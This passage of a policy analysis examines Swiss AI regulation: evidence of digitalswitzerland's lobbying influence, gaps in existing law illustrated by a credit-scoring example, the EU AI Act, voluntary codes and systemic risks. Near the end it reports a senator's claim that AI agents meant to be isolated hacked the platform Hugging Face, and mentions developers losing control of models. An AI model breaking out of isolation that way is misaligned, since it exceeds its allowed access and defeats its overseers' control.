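Self-commitments are missing from the table because the 2023 paper contains no explicit request for them. The Federal Council's decision provided for non-binding measures, including self-declaration agreements and industry solutions. Three months later, the association proposed sector-specific self-commitments in its slides. It may have suggested them privately before then, but judging by the public sequence, it looks more like the association adopted the government's idea than the reverse.

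Even the close match has other plausible causes. In 2019, the federal working group on AI had already found existing law sufficient in principle. According to the OECD, the Federal Council dissolved the group a year later and made OFCOM responsible for regularly assessing how its AI guidelines were being applied. OFCOM then helped lead the review that produced the 2025 decision. The administration therefore leaned towards existing law almost four years before the association published its paper, and before the association merged with ICTswitzerland.

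Between 2019 and 2025 the government moved towards more law, largely because it wanted to ratify the AI Convention. If business lobbying had any effect, it probably helped to limit that shift. The administration also had its own reason not to copy the EU AI Act, since the EU might have refused to recognise the Swiss rules anyway.

The business federation economiesuisse, the digital industry's association Swico and the Swiss Bankers Association largely shared digitalswitzerland's position that Switzerland should use existing law and avoid a general AI act. They did not agree on every detail, and economiesuisse rejected all AI-specific legislation. Because several large associations wanted the same broad outcome, and economiesuisse staff even helped to write digitalswitzerland's paper, we cannot tell from the outcome which of them influenced it.

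### What would count as proof?

A stronger case that digitalswitzerland influenced policy would need a dated request to officials, a record of how they handled it, and a later decision that used its wording or changed course. For the February 2025 decision, only the first is available, and only in part. The 2023 paper came before the government's review, but it was a public discussion paper, not a submission on a government proposal.

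OFCOM and the foreign ministry heard from business during the review, but no published minutes show what digitalswitzerland told them or how they responded. According to the Swiss government's overview, its options are based on country, legal, sectoral and economic analyses, though officials can also be influenced by people they do not cite. A journalist or researcher could request officials' correspondence with digitalswitzerland under the Swiss freedom of information law, which might provide better evidence of its influence than further comparison of position papers.

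Shared wording is weak evidence of the association's influence. Rösti speaks of "smart, agile rules", and the association's 2025 slides call for "smart governance" that is "agile and pragmatic". But these are stock phrases in business policy, and his officials worked on the plan, so either side could have borrowed them from the other.

The campaign for the digitalisation article is much better documented. In December 2024 digitalswitzerland (2024) publicly supported a motion for it, arguing that disputes over federal and cantonal powers had delayed several digital projects. In spring 2025 digitalswitzerland (2025) repeated the request in a joint submission with Swico, the Swiss Data Alliance and SwissICT. In spring 2026 the Council of States, parliament's upper chamber, approved a corresponding motion from one of its committees, according to digitalswitzerland's *Parliament Sets Course for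 National Data Standards*. The proposal then went to the National Council.

In this case, the requests are public, have clear addressees and came before the vote. But the canton of St. Gallen had also submitted its own initiative on digital transformation, and three other associations had signed the joint letter. digitalswitzerland contributed to a campaign that has succeeded so far, but its own effect is impossible to isolate.

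digitalswitzerland's influence on the adoption of sandboxes is also hard to establish. The association called for them in 2023, but the Canton of Zurich credits its own sandbox with helping to bring them to the national level. Zurich's tests gave officials a working example, from which they can learn more than from a recommendation.

The association more plausibly influenced the voluntary measures that followed the decision. In its 2025 slides, it suggested the media as a candidate for self-commitments. In January 2026 the head of Ringier's Swiss media business discussed joint rule-making at the association's lunch, where OFCOM's director was also on the programme. Three weeks later Rösti chaired a meeting of the government's own advisory board on digital policy. The Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026) reports that participants discussed self-regulation by the media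 and energy industries. By October OFCOM had published its guide for self-regulatory codes.

Given this sequence, digitalswitzerland may have helped put the policy into practice, and perhaps helped choose which industries went first. The ministry could also have already decided to promote voluntary codes and found a willing partner in the association. Determining which explanation is right would require knowing who first proposed the media example and whether passages from the action plan's drafts appeared in OFCOM's guide.

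Other organisations have taken the lead in supporting a new parliamentary group on AI. Just under 30 of the 246 members of parliament formed the group in October 2026, ahead of the consultation on the bill. Its president is Dominik Blunschy, a National Council member from the Centre party. Inside IT's *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026) lists the software company Salesforce and SwissAI, an association of AI users, as the group's supporters and does not mention digitalswitzerland. The group plans two events a year during parliamentary sessions, and visits to companies and institutions, so that members can see how AI works before they decide on its rules.

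## Does the case for light, sector-based rules hold up?

Business associations usually start their case for light rules with existing Swiss law. In *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat*, economiesuisse welcomed the February 2025 decision because it builds on that law and changes it only at specific points. digitalswitzerland agrees, and thinks voluntary promises can cover some of what the law does not. The claim about existing law is the easiest to check because the government's lawyers have reviewed that law.

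### What existing law covers

The claim is true but incomplete. Swiss law applies to AI in full, according to the Federal Office of Justice's *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen* (2024). The criminal code, for example, punishes anyone who misuses another person's identity to cause harm or gain an unlawful advantage, whether they use a forged letter or a deepfake.

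But a law can apply to AI and still leave people without protection. The office described the gaps in more detail in a briefing for a workshop on the AI Convention in October 2025, *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats*. Four of them matter most here:

| Area | What Swiss law provides | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Duties to inform people when an organisation processes their personal data | A general duty to tell people they are dealing with AI, or to label AI-generated content |
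| Discrimination between private parties | Protection in certain fields, such as equality of women and men at work | A general ban |
| Impact assessment | An assessment of data protection risks when these are high | Cover for systems that use no personal data, and full cover for other rights, such as protection from discrimination |
| Supervision | Partial powers for the data protection commissioner, the financial regulator FINMA, OFCOM and the cantons | An authority for everything the AI Convention covers; some existing ones are also not independent enough |

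Defenders of the present system can fairly reply that the gap in protection against discrimination is older than AI, and that a company can treat customers unequally without any software. Some people in Switzerland want a general equal treatment law for this reason, and the Federal Office of Justice notes that stronger anti-discrimination law would help with AI too. Such a law would be technology-neutral, as digitalswitzerland's 2023 working group wanted, but it would not be light, because it would place a large new burden on private business.

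AI also makes the old gap worse. Many companies can buy the same biased program, so it can affect far more people than a prejudiced clerk in one branch. Those it rejects will often struggle to prove why, because it is hard to reconstruct which criteria the program used.

Several critics want rules that apply across sectors. The civil-rights group Digitale Gesellschaft proposed a general law on automated decisions in 2022, with duties that increase with risk. AlgorithmWatch CH, which studies the social effects of algorithms, and the trade union Syndicom have asked for employees to have more say when employers introduce such systems. National Council member Barbara Gysi sought to strengthen employees' participation rights in a 2023 motion. The government's legal analysis gives these critics some support. It found that general transparency rules would often improve protection in other areas,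 such as civil liability, where someone who wants compensation for a faulty decision first has to find out how it was made.

Relying on existing law has also been a reason to delay new rules. In 2023 Raphaël Mahaim, a Green member of the National Council, asked for rules on deepfakes in public life. The Federal Council advised against the motion, partly because its review of AI regulation was still to come, and the National Council rejected it on 6 May 2025. datenrecht.ch reports that a duty to label deepfakes came up but that parliament did not introduce one. The government pointed to its planned AI bill, whose draft is still not public.

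The government likewise called specific bans premature in its answer to a question from the National Council, according to datenrecht.ch's *Interpellation Marti (25.3199)*. Officials did put bans on the agenda of the October 2025 workshop, with emotion recognition and social scoring as possible candidates. A ban in ordinary law would be mostly symbolic for public authorities, because the constitution already forbids them to restrict fundamental rights without a legal basis. That rule does not bind companies, so parliament would have to pass an explicit prohibition to stop a private employer from using cameras to read its staff's emotions.

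### A loan application under three sets of rules

Suppose a lender in Zurich uses a program to score applicants and refuses a loan to a woman with a low score. Her rights under current Swiss law depend on whether an employee took part in the decision, which she may never learn.

If a program alone refuses a loan applicant, the data protection act requires the lender to tell her that the decision was automated and let her give her point of view. She can also ask about the logic behind the decision. If an employee sees the program's score and turns her down, these duties do not apply, even if the employee follows the score nearly every time. The Federal Office of Justice gives almost the same example, a simple score that feeds into a decision. A lender could therefore avoid most of its duty to explain by having an employee make the final decision.

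She may suspect that the program marked her down for her nationality. Private lenders are not bound by a general ban on discrimination, and the act on equality between women and men deals with employment. She could invoke the civil code's protection of personality, but she would have to show how the program assessed her, which she cannot see.

The lender may have had to assess the risks beforehand. It decides for itself whether the risks are high enough to require an assessment, and the law does not directly punish it for skipping one. If a high risk remains despite its safeguards, it should normally consult the data protection commissioner, but it can ask its own data protection adviser instead. Private companies therefore consult the commissioner very rarely.

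Once a case comes to light, the commissioner can order an assessment, threaten a fine of up to 250,000 francs if the lender disobeys, and stop the processing. If the lender is a bank, FINMA also supervises how it governs its AI and manages the risks, though that is different from deciding whether this applicant was treated fairly.

She would be better protected in Munich, at least once the relevant rules apply. The EU AI Act classes programs that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The supplier has to check its data for possible bias, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. The lender has to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use and tell applicants that it uses such a system. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision, even if an employee signed the letter.

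EU data protection law had already moved in this direction. In a December 2023 case about Schufa, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

The AI Convention would not help her directly, because parliament first has to turn it into Swiss law. However, its provision on legal remedies covers decisions based substantially on an AI system, as well as those the system makes alone. The Federal Office of Justice concludes that legislators probably need to act on partly automated decisions. The treaty also calls for independent supervision and a risk assessment that goes beyond data protection. But Switzerland has leeway in how it applies the treaty to private companies, so a weak bill could leave her little better off than she is today.

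Parliament could close much of this gap with one amendment extending the data protection act's existing duties to partly automated decisions in every sector. Because digitalswitzerland prefers targeted changes to existing laws, it would find this amendment hard to reject on principle and would have to argue about the cost.

### Do lighter rules help innovation?

Some evidence suggests that a broad digital law can reduce innovation. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), the economist Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied Google's app store before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect. They estimated that the regulation caused about a third of the available apps to exit the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half.

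That is a large effect, and it deserves more attention than the usual general warnings about bureaucracy. But it concerns privacy rules for apps, many of them small, and it leaves the value of the privacy people gained largely unmeasured. It also does not compare one general law with sector laws that impose equally strict duties. A Swiss company that sells the same scoring program to banks, employers and insurers might find three laws more expensive to follow than one.

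digitalswitzerland's economic figures do not fill this hole. Its study with Google estimated the value of using AI, not how much of that value a stricter law would cost.

Critics of light rules also argue on economic grounds that people will use AI more readily if they trust it. Gerhard Andrey (2026), in *Parldigi direkt*, argues for innovation through trust and wants the Geneva summit to produce concrete results. digitalswitzerland can accept the aim, which the government shares, and reply that education and good practice build trust as well as law does. Neither side has shown how much any particular rule would add to trust.

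In the DigitalBarometer 2026, a survey that digitalswitzerland co-published, 48% of respondents expect AI's opportunities to outweigh its risks. Asked about digitalisation's effect on society, 41% judge it negative and 34% positive. These results do not contradict each other, since the second question covered digitalisation as a whole and not just AI.

They are also a poor guide to what rules people want. Someone who expects great benefits from AI may still want an authority to check credit scores, and someone who dislikes digitalisation may also distrust regulators. The 52% who did not choose the optimistic answer on AI cannot all be counted as pessimists, because some may see risks and opportunities as equal or have no opinion. The survey could support self-commitments or a stricter law only if it included answers to a question about regulation.

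### Exporters and the moving European rules

Light Swiss rules save an exporter little, since the EU AI Act binds it anyway. The main savings go to firms that serve only the Swiss market, such as the Zurich lender with no customers abroad.

How much an exporter loses without EU recognition depends on the product. A supplier of credit-scoring software can generally check its own system against the EU AI Act, so it needs an authorised representative in the EU but not a testing body there. A maker of medical devices is worse off, because its product may need an assessment by an outside body, and without mutual recognition that body has to be in the EU. Such firms need a mutual recognition agreement with the EU, and a light Swiss AI law would do little for them.

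The Federal Office of Justice found that moving close to the EU AI Act would require extensive legislation, and the EU could still refuse recognition. In the answer reported by datenrecht.ch, the government ruled out adopting the Act directly but kept open product safety rules for particular sectors or products. Parliament could then bring the law on machinery or medical devices into line with the EU's and leave other laws unchanged. This is probably the best argument for a sector-based approach, because the exporters' problem differs from product to product.

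The EU's own changes also support waiting, because if Switzerland had copied the Act in early 2025, it would soon have had to revise its version. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties as part of its Digital Omnibus simplification package. For uses such as credit scoring, the duties would apply by December 2027 at the latest, instead of August 2026. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they would apply by August 2028 instead of August 2027.

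The duties have only been postponed, so Swiss suppliers still have to prepare for them. Digital4Planet, which campaigns for sustainable digitalisation, thinks the Omnibus weakens the principles behind EU data protection and AI law and helps the largest cloud companies more than small firms. It fears that "lean" regulation in the Swiss AI Action Plan means something similar. It offers little evidence for this comparison, but its point about small firms is worth testing, because a rule that burdens digitalswitzerland's largest members may protect its smaller ones.

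### Who enforces a voluntary code?

Digital4Planet calls governance the most controversial part of the action plan. It wants the Swiss public to rely less on suppliers' own declarations and more on checks that would stand up in court, including on fundamental rights and labour standards. digitalswitzerland can answer that it proposes self-commitments to supplement the law.

Whether voluntary commitments are enough depends on what happens when a company breaks them. The Federal Office of Justice distinguishes self-regulation, in which private bodies write and apply their own rules, from co-regulation, in which the state takes an active part, for example by approving an industry's code or legally requiring companies to follow the current technical standard. Swiss data protection law already includes such arrangements, but no legal mechanism connects voluntary AI codes with binding law.

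The media industry, digitalswitzerland's own example, is a good test of light, sector-based rules because it has had an AI code since 2026. No legal mechanism backs the code, so its enforcement depends entirely on the procedure the media companies have agreed among themselves. A reader deceived by an unlabelled AI image cannot ask a public authority to enforce the code.

The Swiss Press Council, the complaints body for journalism, has also issued guidelines on AI. Anyone can complain to it, and it publishes its findings, but it cannot fine a newspaper or award damages. A public reprimand may still hurt, because news organisations depend on their reputations and readily report rivals' mistakes.

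There is a good reason to let the media regulate itself, since officials who supervised how journalists work could threaten press freedom. Lenders have no comparable reason to be exempt from supervision. Their decisions are private, so the public and competitors rarely hear about bad ones, and rejected applicants often lack the information to complain. Even if the media code works well, it may therefore be weak evidence that self-commitments would work in banking or recruitment.

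Co-regulation could meet part of the objection. A banking code might require lenders to test their scoring programs for bias every year, with an authority approving the code and publishing the results. Companies would keep their influence over the technical details, and loan applicants would have someone to turn to. The Federal Office of Justice's list of questions for the bill includes what legal weight codes should carry, which OFCOM's voluntary guide cannot settle.

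### Risks that belong to no sector

Sector laws work best when a risk arises in a recognisable use, such as lending or surgery. The risk that a general-purpose model helps someone attack computer networks, or that its developer loses control of it, does not belong to any one sector. The law firm Wenger Vieli notes in *Schweizer KI Regulierung nimmt Form an* that existing Swiss law has hardly any tools against systemic risks, which are those that could seriously damage a whole society or economy. It adds that the Federal Council's approach still leaves room for rules like the EU's. The EU AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and Switzerland has announced nothing equivalent.

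In September 2026 Baptiste Hurni, a Social Democrat in the Council of States, attacked Rösti's call for "minimal regulation" at the Geneva summit. Hurni (2026), in *IA*, pointed to warnings from inside the leading AI companies, and to AI agents that had hacked the platform Hugging Face although they were supposed to be isolated. He wants an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with neutral observers who report on AI developers. The body could declare moratoria when a system crossed scientific thresholds. He would also ban AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement.

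Hurni's argument partly helps the defenders of light Swiss rules. He accepts that international competition prevents any country from slowing down alone, and concludes that countries must act together. Most of the strongest models come from American and Chinese companies, and Switzerland cannot legislate how those companies train them. It could still impose obligations on companies that offer such models to Swiss customers, as the EU does, but its much smaller market gives it less bargaining power.

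A preference for few rules at home does not settle much about what Switzerland should seek abroad. A government could reasonably keep its domestic law light and press for a strict treaty on the most dangerous systems. At digitalswitzerland's forum in September, held days after several technology leaders had called for a slowdown, Rösti said that the summit "does not replace domestic political processes" but offers a framework for them, according to La Télé's *Rösti veut que le sommet sur l'IA cadre le débat en Suisse* (2026).

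Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat in the National Council, and 14 co-signatories submitted a motion in the same autumn session to make the government go further. They want the government to use the summit to start an international process towards a binding agreement, as ambitious as possible, on severe risks from especially capable AI. Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reports that the Federal Council opposed the motion in November, although it partly shares the concern. Its opposition is only a recommendation, and parliament can still adopt the motion.
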